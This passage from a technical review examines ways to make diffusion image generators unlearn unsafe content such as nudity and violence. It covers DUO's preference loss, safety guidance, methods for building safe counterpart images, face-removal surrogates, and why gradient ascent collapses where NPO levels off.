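$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta_\theta(x^+) - \Delta_\theta(x^-)]\big)\,\big(\nabla E^+ - \nabla E^-\big)\Big].$$

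A training step moves against this gradient, so it lowers the error on the safe image, as in ordinary training, and raises the error on the unsafe one, which is gradient ascent. DUO adds a weight in front, $\sigma(\cdot)$, which starts at one half for every pair and shrinks as the model learns to separate the two images.

Suppose $\beta = 500$, and training has raised the unsafe image's error by 0.004 and lowered the safe image's by 0.002. The weight is now $\sigma(-3)$, or about 0.05, a tenth of its initial value. With $\beta = 250$ it would still be 0.18, and with $\beta = 2{,}000$ it would be practically zero. With a larger $\beta$, training therefore weakens sooner and the model stays closer to the original. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model can degenerate without this weight.

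Park and colleagues include the limit $\beta \to 0$ among their ablations. Because $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient, they divide the learning rate by the same factor whenever they raise $\beta$. With that correction, the weight on the gradient stays at one half throughout training in the limit. The method then reduces to gradient ascent on the unsafe images and ordinary training on the safe ones, both at full strength for the whole run.

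$\beta$ is a weaker limit than the derivation suggests. In ordinary preference data, people disagree, so the best-fitting difference in reward is finite. In DUO's data, the safe image always wins, so only an infinite difference fits perfectly, and the corresponding $p^*$ gives the unsafe images zero probability for any $\beta$. The loss falls from 0.69 at the start to 0.05 when the number inside $\sigma$ reaches 3, and continues to fall after that. $\beta$ therefore controls how quickly the training signal weakens, but the model's final state depends on how long training runs.

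The loss also doesn't guarantee that the model keeps the safe image, because it rewards only the gap between the two images' errors. If the unsafe image's error rises by 0.02 and the safe image's by 0.01, the loss improves even though the model has become worse at both. The same thing happened in the toy model with overlapping directions, where the safe image's score fell along with the unsafe one's. The divergence in the derivation covers every image the model could produce, but the loss measures $\Delta_\theta$ only on the images in the pairs. The first term therefore doesn't restrain how the model changes on other images, such as a picture of a teapot.

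The second term feeds pure random noise to the model and its frozen copy and penalises any difference between their predictions. At this noise level, the safe and unsafe images are almost indistinguishable because both have practically disappeared. NAVER Cloud notes that such inputs carry no information about preferences. Any change in the model's prediction here is therefore a side effect. Generation also begins from pure noise, and its early steps settle the broad composition, so the term should help the model produce roughly the same pictures as before for harmless prompts.

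This protection needs no data beyond random numbers, so a provider with only unsafe images could use it unchanged. However, it constrains just one of 1,000 noise levels, and the others benefit only because the same network handles them all. Patel and colleagues use a broader term in their own method, which keeps predictions for the safe images close to the reference model's at many noise levels, but that term requires paired safe images.

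DUO also keeps the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the network, unchanged to avoid tying the unlearning to particular words. Patel and colleagues do the same, and they give the network the unsafe prompt for both images in a pair. If the safe image came with a safe prompt, the model could reduce the loss by responding differently to the words, and someone who described the unsafe image in other words might still get it.

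### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Park and colleagues ran their main experiments in 2024 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released model from 2022, using 256 image pairs. They tested the unlearned models against simulated attackers trying to bypass the unlearning. Some attackers could only submit prompts, while others had the model's weights and could search for inputs that no one would write by hand.

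DUO blocked close to 90 per cent of the adversarial prompts for nudity. The quality of ordinary pictures barely changed, with an FID on everyday captions between 13.59 and 13.65, compared to 13.52 for the original model. As with the other methods, a moderate loss in the model's ability to draw people would not show up in this average.

The table that reports these figures also lists a CLIP score of 19.88 for DUO, compared with 30.95 for the original model. This is implausible because it would mean that the images had lost a third of their measured fit to the captions, although DUO was meant to preserve the model's output for such prompts in these tests. FID can't show whether this happened, because it ignores captions. But when Patel and colleagues trained a compressed model with DUO, its CLIP score fell only from 0.3061 to 0.3042. The 19.88 is most likely a misprint, so it isn't good evidence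 that DUO weakens the match between prompts and images.

DUO did less well on violence than on nudity. One likely reason is that violence covers more kinds of content. A negative prompt for violence might list bleeding, suffering, guns and horror, which have little in common visually, so a pair that removes blood doesn't help the model unlearn guns. Violence also has no single clear opposite, the way "dressed" is the opposite of "naked".

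Park and colleagues also ran DUO on Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer instead of the convolutional network in older versions. It also learns a slightly different task. Training mixes image and noise as $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, with $t$ between 0 and 1, and the model predicts the difference $\epsilon - x_0$. For a given $x_t$, the error in this prediction is the error in the implied noise divided by $1-t$. DUO can therefore compare the two images in the same way, with different weights for different noise levels, and its loss does not depend on the convolutional design.

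The most useful ablation for a provider varies the number of pairs. Using more than 64 pairs brought little further gain, so a provider with 200 reported images already has more than enough. This fits the idea that matched pairs cancel the content they share, however many pairs there are.

The other ablations vary the strength of the second term, the value of $\beta$ and the random seed. None removes only the safe images, though such a run would be easy to do. Without $\Delta_\theta(x^+)$, the first term becomes $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_\theta(x^-)\big)$, the form of negative preference optimisation (NPO), and the second term is unchanged. Comparing how well the resulting model and DUO's model draw people would show whether preservation comes mainly from the safe images or from the weight and the pure-noise term. Without that comparison, the good FID is evidence only for the method as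 a whole.

Another missing test is to shuffle the pairs, so that each unsafe image is paired with another image's safe counterpart. Judging by the gradient, this might do less harm than one would expect. Every pair has a weight of one half at the start of training, so the average step depends only on the average over all the safe images minus the average over all the unsafe ones. Shuffling changes neither average. Exact matching can still help, because matched images cancel more cleanly within the small batches used in training, and because the weights later differ from pair to pair. But at first, the editing mainly contributes a set of safe images with the right proportions, which an unmatched collection could also supply, as in the toy model.

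### Adding safety guidance to a DUO model

A provider that runs the model itself could try to strengthen DUO by steering each image away from unsafe words during generation. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that the two protections often work poorly together. They trained DUO models at four values of $\beta$ and combined them with either of two existing guidance methods. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) subtracts the direction in which a list of unsafe words would push the image. SAFREE adjusts the parts of a prompt that lie too close to such words.

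According to Shin and colleagues, the failure occurs because the word "nudity" no longer produces nudity after unlearning. Guidance therefore steers away from a direction that no longer leads to nudity, which changes the picture without making it much safer.

Their remedy is to replace the words with an embedding that still leads to unsafe images. They freeze the unlearned model and search for the input vector $c$ that makes it best at predicting the noise in a set of unsafe images:

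$$c_* = \arg\min_c\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2$$

Attackers use the same search to bring back forgotten content. Here the provider uses the result as the thing to steer away from.

Each cell in the table gives SLD's defence success rate in per cent, followed by its prior preservation. Shin and colleagues used 95 adversarial prompts for nudity and 150 risky prompts for violence. They judged violence with an image classifier rather than GPT-4o, so their violence figures aren't comparable with those of Park and colleagues.

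| Content | $\beta$ | DUO alone | DUO and unsafe words | DUO and learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 250 | 90 / 0.54 | 95 / 0.54 | 100 / 0.42 |
| Nudity | 500 | 93 / 0.70 | 94 / 0.68 | 98 / 0.56 |
| Nudity | 1,000 | 72 / 0.77 | 72 / 0.74 | 99 / 0.63 |
| Nudity | 2,000 | 44 / 0.80 | 48 / 0.78 | 94 / 0.71 |
| Violence | 250 | 61 / 0.32 | 56 / 0.31 | 62 / 0.22 |
| Violence | 500 | 75 / 0.63 | 77 / 0.64 | 81 / 0.42 |
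| Violence | 1,000 | 61 / 0.82 | 76 / 0.78 | 88 / 0.69 |
| Violence | 2,000 | 19 / 0.92 | 58 / 0.83 | 76 / 0.79 |

The column for DUO alone also provides a second look at the original experiments. It reproduces the success rate of about 90 per cent on nudity, but prior preservation is only 0.70 at $\beta = 500$. Raising $\beta$ to 2,000 improves preservation to 0.80, but more than half of the adversarial prompts then succeed. For violence, lowering $\beta$ from 500 to 250 halved preservation, and the classifier flagged more images instead of fewer. Perhaps the model was so damaged by then that even its failed images looked disturbing.

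On nudity, the unsafe words raised the success rate by at most five percentage points with SLD. SAFREE raised it from 44 to 57 per cent at $\beta = 2{,}000$ but cut it from 93 to 84 per cent at $\beta = 500$. Violence is an exception to the claim in the paper's title. At $\beta = 2{,}000$, where DUO had changed the model least, the words raised the success rate from 19 to 58 per cent. At $\beta = 1{,}000$ they raised it to 76 per cent with a preservation of 0.78, both better than DUO alone achieved at $\beta = 500$. The words evidently still work when the model hasn't fully unlearned what they refer to.

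The learned embedding raised the success rate and lowered prior preservation in every row. Changing $\beta$ also trades one for the other, so a fairer comparison is with DUO alone at a different $\beta$. For nudity, a weakly trained model with the embedding ($\beta = 2{,}000$) scores 94 per cent for success and 0.71 for prior preservation, while DUO alone at $\beta = 500$ scores 93 per cent and 0.70. The success rates differ by a single prompt, so the embedding gains almost nothing over choosing a better $\beta$. For violence, the embedding gains much more, scoring 88 per cent and 0.69 against 75 per cent and 0.63 for DUO alone.

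DUO makes nudity much harder to generate, but much of the model's knowledge of it remains. At $\beta = 500$, 7 of the 95 adversarial prompts still produced nudity, although NAVER Cloud says a DUO model can't generate harmful content however someone phrases the prompt. The search also found a vector in each DUO model that stands for the forgotten content. When Shin and colleagues used the vector from the $\beta = 500$ model to guide the other three models, it produced nudity with success rates of at least 90 per cent. It also made the original Stable Diffusion produce a harmful image.

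Learning the embedding requires no safe counterparts. Shin and colleagues used 77 unsafe images for nudity and 150 for violence, and training took about 15 minutes per model on one graphics card. The provider with 200 reported images could do the same, though the protection would last only while the provider controlled how people ran the model.

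## When a safe counterpart exists and how one is made

Matched photographs are rare because people seldom take the same picture twice, once with the subject naked and once clothed. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, call finding such pairs in the wild intractable, and Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETYPAIRS*, call it challenging. Both groups instead made pairs by editing images, as DUO does, and each produced at least a thousand. To make pairs this way, a provider needs a description of what is wrong with an image, an editor that can remove the problem and a way to check the result.

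Safe counterparts to nude images are quick to make. Kim, Cha and colleagues' method, PAIR, uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate images of naked people and RealEdit, a model that edits pictures according to written instructions, to clothe them. Making 1,000 pairs took 83 minutes on one graphics card, including 37 minutes of editing. At that editing speed, the provider could clothe the people in its 200 reported images in about seven minutes.

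Safe counterparts for other content take much longer to make. Helbling and colleagues made 1,510 pairs in about three days on four graphics cards, starting with unsafe images from an existing dataset that covered nine kinds of content. For each image, a language model wrote an editing instruction based on a caption, a written safety policy and an explanation of how the image broke the policy. An automatic check rejected 72 per cent of the edits and people rejected 23 per cent of the rest, so only about one attempt in five succeeded. The team made the pairs to test and train classifiers that detect unsafe images, but the procedure would suit unlearning too.

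The success rate also depends on how strict the check is. DUO's detector tests only whether the edited image is safe, while PAIR tests only whether the two images are similar. PAIR ranks the pairs by SSIM, a score that compares brightness, contrast and structure, and drops the 73 least similar out of 1,073. An edit that changed nothing would therefore get a perfect score and be kept. Helbling and colleagues test both safety and similarity, using about five yes-or-no questions per edit about what should and shouldn't have changed. In one case, the questions revealed that the editor had needlessly altered a flag. The questions are deliberately concrete because general-purpose models are poor at judging safety directly. Given the policy and one image at a time, GPT-4o recognised only 39 per cent of the unsafe images in the finished pairs.

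### Blurred copies, rewritten prompts and edited pictures

Every unsafe image can be paired with a blurred copy of itself, which takes no description or editing model to make. *SafeGen* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) unlearns nudity by changing only the self-attention layers, which relate the parts of a picture to one another and don't take the prompt as input, so training them requires images but no text. Park and colleagues explain that SafeGen's targets are blurred versions of the unsafe images, so the model learns to produce a blur where it would have produced nudity. Li and colleagues report that this removes 99.4 per cent of sexual content. Their tests included 400 prompts optimised to get past safety measures and 56,000 that a captioning model wrote for real pictures.

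But blurring removes sharpness as well as nudity. In the toy model, sharpness would be a fourth number, with $(1,1,1,1)$ for the unsafe image and $(0,1,1,0)$ for the blurred one. Subtracting leaves $(1,0,0,1)$, so the model would lose the ability to make sharp pictures along with nude ones. SafeGen trains directly towards the blurred image instead of subtracting, but Park and colleagues worry that such training could also harm the model's ability to generate. Li and colleagues found that harmless images kept their quality. The clearer harm is to people whose prompts trigger the blur. *PromptSafe* (2025), which introduces a competing method, criticizes SafeGen's outputs as often vague or empty of meaning. This matters little for requests for pornography, but it is a problem when someone asked for a beach scene.

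A language model can also produce counterparts by rewriting prompts. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), first released as SafetyDPO, starts with a list of 723 harmful concepts. For each concept, a language model writes an unsafe prompt and then removes the unsafe part while changing as little else as possible. The image generator makes a picture from each version. This approach needs no existing unsafe images, but Park and colleagues rejected it for DUO because changing the prompt also changes the rest of the picture.

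AlignGuard partly makes up for this with quantity. Its dataset has 23,690 prompts, so random differences between the two pictures should largely average out. It also trains on each pair twice, with the DPO loss from the previous section:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(x^+, x^- \mid c^-) + L_{\text{DPO}}(x^+, x^- \mid c^+)$$

The first term trains the model to respond to the unsafe prompt $c^-$ with the safe picture. On its own, this would reward the model for ignoring what people ask for, so the second term trains it to prefer the safe picture for the safe prompt $c^+$ as well, which describes that picture. Another problem, which more data doesn't fix, is that unsafe prompts often fail to produce unsafe pictures. Liu and colleagues put the probability of an inappropriate image at 0.43 for their dataset, compared with 0.06 for everyday captions. Without filtering, many pairs will therefore contrast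 two harmless pictures, and the preference between them will be arbitrary.

PAIR uses both edited pictures and captions. It builds on ESD, which trains the model to respond to an unwanted prompt with the reference model's prediction for an empty prompt, pushed further away from the unwanted concept. PAIR replaces the empty prompt with the safe counterpart. Given a noisy unsafe image and its caption, the model learns to predict

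$$\hat\epsilon^{+} - \eta\,(\hat\epsilon^{-} - \hat\epsilon^{+}).$$

Here $\hat\epsilon^{+}$ is the reference model's prediction given the safe caption and safe image, $\hat\epsilon^{-}$ is its prediction given the unsafe caption and image, and $\eta$ is 7. An add-on lets the model take the images as part of the prompt. A second round of training uses only the captions, since people will prompt the model with words alone.

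On risky prompts, PAIR cut the share of images with nudity from 51 to 2.7 per cent, against 8 per cent for ESD. It preserved the original pictures only slightly better than ESD, although closer preservation is the expected benefit of a safe counterpart. PAIR's images averaged 75.1 on a 100-point scale of similarity to the originals (SSIM), and ESD's averaged 74.6. SSIM may be too crude to show the difference, because clothing someone changes many pixels even if the edit is perfect. In a comparison of four methods, 50 volunteers chose PAIR's image as the best in 49 per cent of cases, judging first whether the nudity was gone and then whether everything else was still there. Adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, one of the attacks used against DUO, still produced nudity 20 per cent of the time.

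The quality of the pairs had a limited effect on unlearning. Kim, Cha and colleagues replaced pairs with faulty ones: an unsafe image paired with itself, a safe image paired with itself, or a pair with the safe and unsafe images swapped. With a quarter of the pairs faulty, nudity rose only from 2.7 to 3.3 per cent. With all 1,000 pairs faulty, it rose to 11.3 per cent, still far below the original 51 per cent. Most of the forgetting must therefore come from the captions. Training on captions alone gave 4.7 per cent, so the images help somewhat, but a provider that can name the content gets most of the benefit without them.

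Nudity rose moderately, to 5 per cent, when the researchers made the safe images with a weaker editor, ordinary Stable Diffusion with a negative prompt. This is close to DUO's procedure. Adding pairs reduced nudity from 6.7 per cent with 100 pairs to 3.3 with 500, but only to 2.3 with 10,000. These figures look like fractions of 300 test images. If so, using 10,000 pairs instead of 1,000 resulted in one fewer unsafe image.

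### Violence, styles and objects

Nudity is the easiest case because clothing is an obvious substitute. DUO doesn't require a safe word such as "dressed". Park and colleagues use one where it is available and otherwise only steer the image editor away from the unsafe word, in which case the replacement depends on the editor.

Park and colleagues found it hard to unlearn violence with a single adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model, so they trained four, for blood, suffering, guns and horror, and merged them. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained on many concepts at once. They point out that the model has to learn about context to distinguish a harmless kitchen with knives from a scene of someone threatening a person with a knife. They too trained a separate adapter for each category. To merge them, they kept, for each neuron, the version from the adapter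 that most often reacted most strongly to unsafe prompts.

SAFETYPAIRS doesn't need one word for every image because it describes each image separately, so the instruction might be to remove the blood from one picture and the gun from another. This relies on Helbling and colleagues' stated assumption that most unsafe images have only one thing wrong with them. The assumption is also why they turn unsafe images into safe ones and not the reverse, since there are many ways to make a safe image unsafe. It may not hold for a street fight, where the weapon, the injuries, the postures and the onlookers' faces may all be part of the violence.

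*FOMO* (Rudnik, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for HunyuanVideo, which generates video from text. The safe counterpart is just a second prompt. For violence, the unsafe prompt describes one person attacking another with a weapon on a city street, and the safe one describes two healthy people talking calmly there. In each training step, the frozen model processes the same half-finished video twice, once with each prompt. Each pass covers only a single step, so differences between the two cannot build up.

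A mask $M$ then limits the change to the parts of each frame that relate to the unsafe words. If $H(c)$ stands for the frozen model's internal activations for prompt $c$, the trained model learns to respond to the unsafe prompt with

$$H(c^-) + \alpha\, M \odot \big(H(c^+) - H(c^-)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Where the mask is zero, the target is the model's original output. A further term, which needs no extra data, also discourages changes outside the mask. The mask therefore does the job that matching does in DUO's pairs.

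FOMO cut the share of violent videos from 59 to 8 per cent on prompts about violence. But in some scenes it is unclear where the unsafe content ends, and therefore what a safe counterpart should keep. One prompt describes a crowd and police officers around a dead body. After unlearning, the body is gone and the people no longer look at the spot where it lay. Removing only the body would have left the crowd staring at an empty patch of road. In another video, a masked burglar enters a house and a woman greets him. Rudnik and colleagues ask what should be preserved when the rest of the scene is part of what the model should forget.

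An artistic style also covers the whole picture, but it causes less trouble because an editor can keep the scene and change the style. PAIR's pairs for Van Gogh replace his style with a generic one. A classifier recognised Van Gogh in 60 per cent of the test images before training and 1 per cent after. The images also stayed closer in content to the originals than ESD's did, scoring 84 against 74 on a similarity measure that depends less on texture. Every picture has some style, so whoever writes the editing instruction decides which style the model will use instead.

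For objects, PAIR uses the same scene with the object removed as the safe counterpart, although Patel and colleagues saw no natural counterpart for golf balls or churches. This method cut the share of images in which a classifier recognised a tench from 80 to 0.4 per cent, and a church from 81 per cent to zero. An attack that searches for prompts to bring the object back succeeded for 3 per cent of tench images and 31 per cent of church images. The church was also harder to remove with the other methods, possibly because little is left in a picture of a church once the church is taken out.

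FOMO replaces one object with another, and Rudnik and colleagues tested how much the choice of replacement matters. They removed ten kinds of object one at a time, replacing each with a close substitute (such as a hot-air balloon for a parachute), a more distant one (such as an aeroplane), or an empty prompt. The table shows how often a classifier's top prediction and top five predictions missed the removed object, and how often its top prediction was still correct for the other nine.

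| Substitute | Removed object missed, one guess (%) | Removed object missed, five guesses (%) | Other objects recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.9 | 11.2 | 71.1 |
| Close | 89.7 | 50.9 | 69.4 |
| More distant | 92.4 | 77.2 | 66.6 |
| Empty prompt | 97.0 | 94.6 | 59.8 |

With a closer substitute, the model forgot less of the target but preserved more of everything else. Part of the gap in the five-guess column comes from the measurement, since a classifier shown a trumpet may well include a French horn among its guesses. But preservation also fell steadily, from 69 to 60 per cent, as the substitutes became less similar. Rudnik and colleagues conclude that FOMO is not very sensitive to the choice of pair. That fits their nudity results better, where five different prompt pairs left between 18 and 22 per cent of videos unsafe. However, all five pairs replaced nudity with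 clothes and varied only the person and the setting, so they didn't test the choice of substitute.

### Faces and mistakes that no prompt describes

A face can only be replaced with another person's face, so when FOMO removes a celebrity, it puts a different person in the same pose and setting. Across five celebrities, the average similarity between the generated face and the real one fell from 0.58 to 0.08. Removing one celebrity also made the other four slightly less recognisable, with their average similarity falling from 0.58 to 0.50.

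Some methods of making a safe counterpart require a model that can generate the person from a name. In *Unlearning the Unpromptable*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed particular faces from a diffusion model that takes no prompts and was trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. They used a face editor called TediGAN to change the identity in each portrait while keeping most of the picture, and they call the edited image a surrogate. Each edit took under five seconds.

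Training then gives the model the noisy original portrait but asks for the noise that would be there if the surrogate were the clean image. With $x^-$ for the original and $x^+$ for the surrogate, the target is

$$\epsilon' = \frac{x_t^- - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^+}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} = \epsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,(x^- - x^+).$$

The second form follows from the formula for adding noise. Where the two portraits have the same pixels, the difference is zero and the target is the ordinary noise, but elsewhere the target steers the model towards the surrogate. The method also trains on a retain set of other portraits. When the forgetting step conflicts with the retaining step, the method removes the conflicting part from the forgetting step.

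Lee and colleagues compared edited faces with cruder surrogates. To test forgetting, they added noise to the target portrait, had the models from before and after unlearning restore it, and used a copy detector to measure how similar the two results were. They counted the target as forgotten if the score was below 0.4. They also compared portraits that the two models generated from the same starting noise, where a low LPIPS distance and a high SSIM mean that little else changed.

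| Surrogate | Copy-detector score | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited face | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Mirror image | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Light noise added | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Heavy noise added | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Light noise leaves the face recognisable, so the model doesn't forget it. Mirroring changes nearly every pixel without changing who the person is, and it did the most damage while achieving only borderline forgetting. With the weakest edits, the score stayed above 0.4. Stronger edits lowered it to 0.19 but did some damage to the other portraits.

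Lee and colleagues also argue, using a linear regression model, that replacing an example can preserve a model better than deleting it. Suppose the model predicts $\hat y$ for an example whose true label is $y$, and let $h$, between 0 and 1, measure how much that example influences its own prediction. Deleting the example has the same effect on the model as changing its label by $(\hat y - y)/(1-h)$, which gives the label the model would have predicted without the example. A smaller change moves the model less, as they say, but the model then stays closer to the original partly because it retains some of the example's influence.

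The same method can correct mistakes that no prompt describes. Stable Diffusion 3 usually draws the Irish flag correctly but sometimes gets it wrong. Unlearning the prompt would remove the correct flags too, and no other prompt produces only the wrong ones. Lee and colleagues instead painted corrections by hand in a drawing program, which required knowing what the flag looks like. For the retain set, they used 100 images generated from the same prompt. Their example pictures show the wrong flag corrected and the good ones unchanged, but they report no measurements for this test.

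DUO also changed flags that it should have kept, perhaps because it has no retain set. Lee and colleagues' method trains on other pictures of the same flag, while DUO has only the pairs and its pure-noise term. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the changes to DUO's use of different prompts for the unsafe and safe images, such as "naked woman" and "dressed woman". That doesn't quite fit DUO's published method, which uses the prompts to help make the pairs but not in the loss.

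### Whether the safe images have to match

Lee and colleagues tested a version of their method that replaced the matching safe image, an edited face, with a random portrait from the retain set at each training step. When they removed one face, edited surrogates worked better than random ones. The LPIPS distance between the old and new models' portraits was 0.35 with edited surrogates and 0.41 with random ones, and the FID between the two collections was 9.8 with edited surrogates and 15.7 with random ones. The random version did about as well as SISS, the subtraction method of Alberti and colleagues, which uses no surrogates and scored 0.43 and 15.7. When Lee and colleagues removed four faces one after another, edited surrogates had a better SSIM (0.88 against 0.80), random ones had a better FID (13.9 against 17.5), and the LPIPS distances were almost equal.

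Random surrogates probably did this well because portraits are so alike. The loss is a squared error, so the safe images affect the average training step only through their average. Training on random portraits therefore pushes the model towards a blurred average face, similar to SafeGen's blurred targets. CelebA-HQ portraits share the same crop and alignment, so their average still has eyes and a mouth in the right places. The average of several hundred photographs of clothed people in kitchens, forests and streets would be a brownish blur.

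Preference losses such as DUO's avoid this problem because they don't train the model to turn an unsafe image into a particular safe one. They lower the error on each safe image separately, so each remains a sharp example of what to keep. Park and colleagues mention Diffusion-KTO, a 2024 method that needs no pairs because it replaces DPO with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from images labelled good or bad one at a time. They also call DUO the first use of preference optimisation for unlearning, so Diffusion-KTO's own results don't show whether it would work for unlearning.

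If it did, the provider could contrast its 200 reported images with a downloaded collection of photographs of clothed people, without editing any images or checking the edits. But the two sets would differ in more than nudity. The reported images came from a generator and the downloaded ones from cameras, so the model could reduce the loss by forgetting the look of generated images and still produce nudity. Generating the safe images with the same model, from prompts about dressed people in similar places, would remove that difference, but the provider would then be back to something close to AlignGuard's loosely matched pairs.

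## Making unsafe images less likely without a safe image

A provider with no safe images can still train the model to get worse at generating unsafe ones. Gradient ascent does nothing else, and the main difficulty is knowing when to stop. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) reduces each image's effect on training as the model forgets it, while Variational Diffusion Unlearning (VDU) keeps the model's weights close to their original values.

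### Why gradient ascent has no stopping point

Gradient ascent minimises $-L_F$, the negative of the usual training loss on the forget set. This raises the prediction error, which has no upper limit. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error before squaring, so the steps grow as the error does, whereas in ordinary training they shrink as the error falls towards zero. Suppose one predicted value misses the true noise by $e$. An ascent step of size $\eta$ changes the miss to $(1+2\eta)e$. With $\eta = 0.01$, the miss doubles every 35 steps and is about a thousand times larger after 350. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which prevents this exponential growth, but the error still keeps growing.

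The damage spreads because the network uses the same weights for every image. In the toy model, each step lowers the scores for nudity, women and forests together, and no later step restores any of them. *ReTrack* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on removing individual training images, reports that gradient ascent usually makes a diffusion model forget the remaining images as well.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, studied this failure in language models and named it catastrophic collapse. They used TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors. A model learns all the biographies, then has to forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them. The forgetting score measures how closely its answers resemble those of a model that never saw the biographies. In the 1 per cent task, gradient ascent reached its best score at the sixth training step and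 then got drastically worse. The model's general usefulness soon fell to zero and its answers turned into gibberish.

Stopping early would avoid the collapse, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop. They could find the best step afterwards by comparing their model with the retrained one. A provider removing nudity has no retrained model, so it would have to pause training every few steps, generate some images and check them for both nudity and general damage.

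### Negative Preference Optimization

NPO starts from DPO, the preference loss behind DUO, and deletes the preferred example. For images, only the unsafe image's likelihood ratio is left:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^-)}\right)$$

Zhang and colleagues wrote this loss for text. The diffusion form follows from the substitution that DUO uses, which replaces the log-likelihood ratio with a change in noise-prediction error. Let $D$ be the rise in the unsafe image's error over the reference model, which is $\Delta_\theta(x^-)$ in DUO's loss:

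$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma(\beta D)$$

Apart from the constant in front, NPO's loss is DUO's preference loss with the error on the safe image held fixed. NPO can therefore lower its loss only by increasing the model's error on the unsafe image, while DUO can also reduce the error on the safe one.

Writing $E^-$ for the unsafe image's current error, the gradient is

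$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\,2\sigma(-\beta D)\,\nabla E^-\,\big].$$

This is the gradient used in gradient ascent, with each example weighted by $2\sigma(-\beta D)$. The weight is 1 at the start, when $D = 0$, and shrinks towards zero as the error rises. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

The table shows the weight for $\beta = 500$ and an estimate of how many steps each method needs to reach a given rise in error. The estimate assumes for simplicity that a step with a weight of 1 always raises the error by 0.0001.

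| Rise in error $D$ | Weight | Steps, gradient ascent | Steps, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.54 | 20 | 27 |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 100 | about 1,500 |
| 0.02 | 0.00009 | 200 | about 220,000 |

NPO behaves almost like gradient ascent at first and then nearly stops. It never stops completely, but training for twice as long as necessary does little extra harm. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple model that classifies examples into two groups. Under gradient ascent, the distance between the model's weights and their starting values grows in proportion to the number of training steps, while under NPO it grows only with the logarithm of that number.

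The proof assumes that the examples in the forget set have almost nothing in common, but 200 pictures of naked people have a lot in common. It also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam rescales the gradient, so its steps shrink much less if the weights of all the examples fall together. Even so, NPO levelled off in the TOFU experiments, which used a variant of Adam, while gradient ascent collapsed under the same training schedule.

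The weight limits how far training pushes the model, but it doesn't select which content in an image becomes less likely. In the toy model, the steps get smaller, but the scores for nudity, women and forests still fall equally. NPO does give different images different weights. If the forest picture's error has risen by 0.01 and a kitchen picture's by only 0.002, the kitchen picture gets 40 times as much weight. Training then lowers the score for kitchens much more than the score for forests. But both pictures show a naked woman, so the score for women keeps falling as long as either picture has any weight.

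The language experiments also suggest that slowing down isn't enough. When the task was to forget 10 per cent of the authors, only NPO with an added loss on the retained biographies forgot them convincingly while keeping most of the model's usefulness. Increasing the weight of that loss from 0 to 2 also improved the forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suspect the retained examples preserve the general form of an answer, leaving NPO to remove the specific facts. The equivalent for images would be to preserve the ability to draw people while removing the nudity, but an unsafe image alone doesn't separate the two.

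*Simplicity Prevails* criticises NPO for measuring progress against the reference model. It argues that this divides the effort badly between easy and hard examples and does little to restrain the early steps, when every example's weight is still close to 1. The paper's alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found that language models trained with SimNPO often drift far from the original and become much less useful, even with a retain loss.

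Keeping the reference model has a further benefit in diffusion models. Noise is much harder to predict in a nearly clean input than in one that is nearly all noise, so the model's prediction error depends heavily on the noise level. Subtracting the reference model's error removes much of that difference. Without the subtraction, a high error might mean only that the training step used a nearly clean image.

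### NPO on image generators

Patel and colleagues' object experiments come closest to testing NPO on image generators. They removed ten kinds of object, one at a time, from a compressed version of Stable Diffusion, using an NPO-style loss and a retention term. On average, a classifier recognised the target object in 64 per cent of images before the removal and in none after the removal. Recognition of the other nine objects fell only from 62.2 to 60.9 per cent. A version of ESD removed the targets almost as completely but cut recognition of the other objects to 37 per cent.

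This is a good result for the combination, but the provider with 200 reported images couldn't reproduce it. The retention term trains the model on the other object classes, and the test measures preservation on those same classes. The loss also prompts the model with the target's name, so the model can learn to change its predictions mainly when the prompt contains that name. The provider's images came without prompts. In Patel and colleagues' experiments on faces and nudity, which used pairs, a weaker retention term led to stronger unlearning and more damage to other images, so the retention term may well account for much of the preservation in the object experiments.

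*Self-NPO* (2025) describes Diffusion-NPO as a method that trains one model to produce images people dislike, then uses it during generation to steer another model away from such images. Despite its name, the method has a different purpose from the missing test.

### Dividing the forget set out of the model

VDU adds a second term to gradient ascent, which penalises changes to the model's weights. Panda, Varun and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints*, derive this term from Bayes' rule. They treat the weights $\theta$ as uncertain and ask how probable each setting is, given the training data. Let $F$ be the forget set and $R$ the rest of the training data. If the examples are independent, Bayes' rule gives

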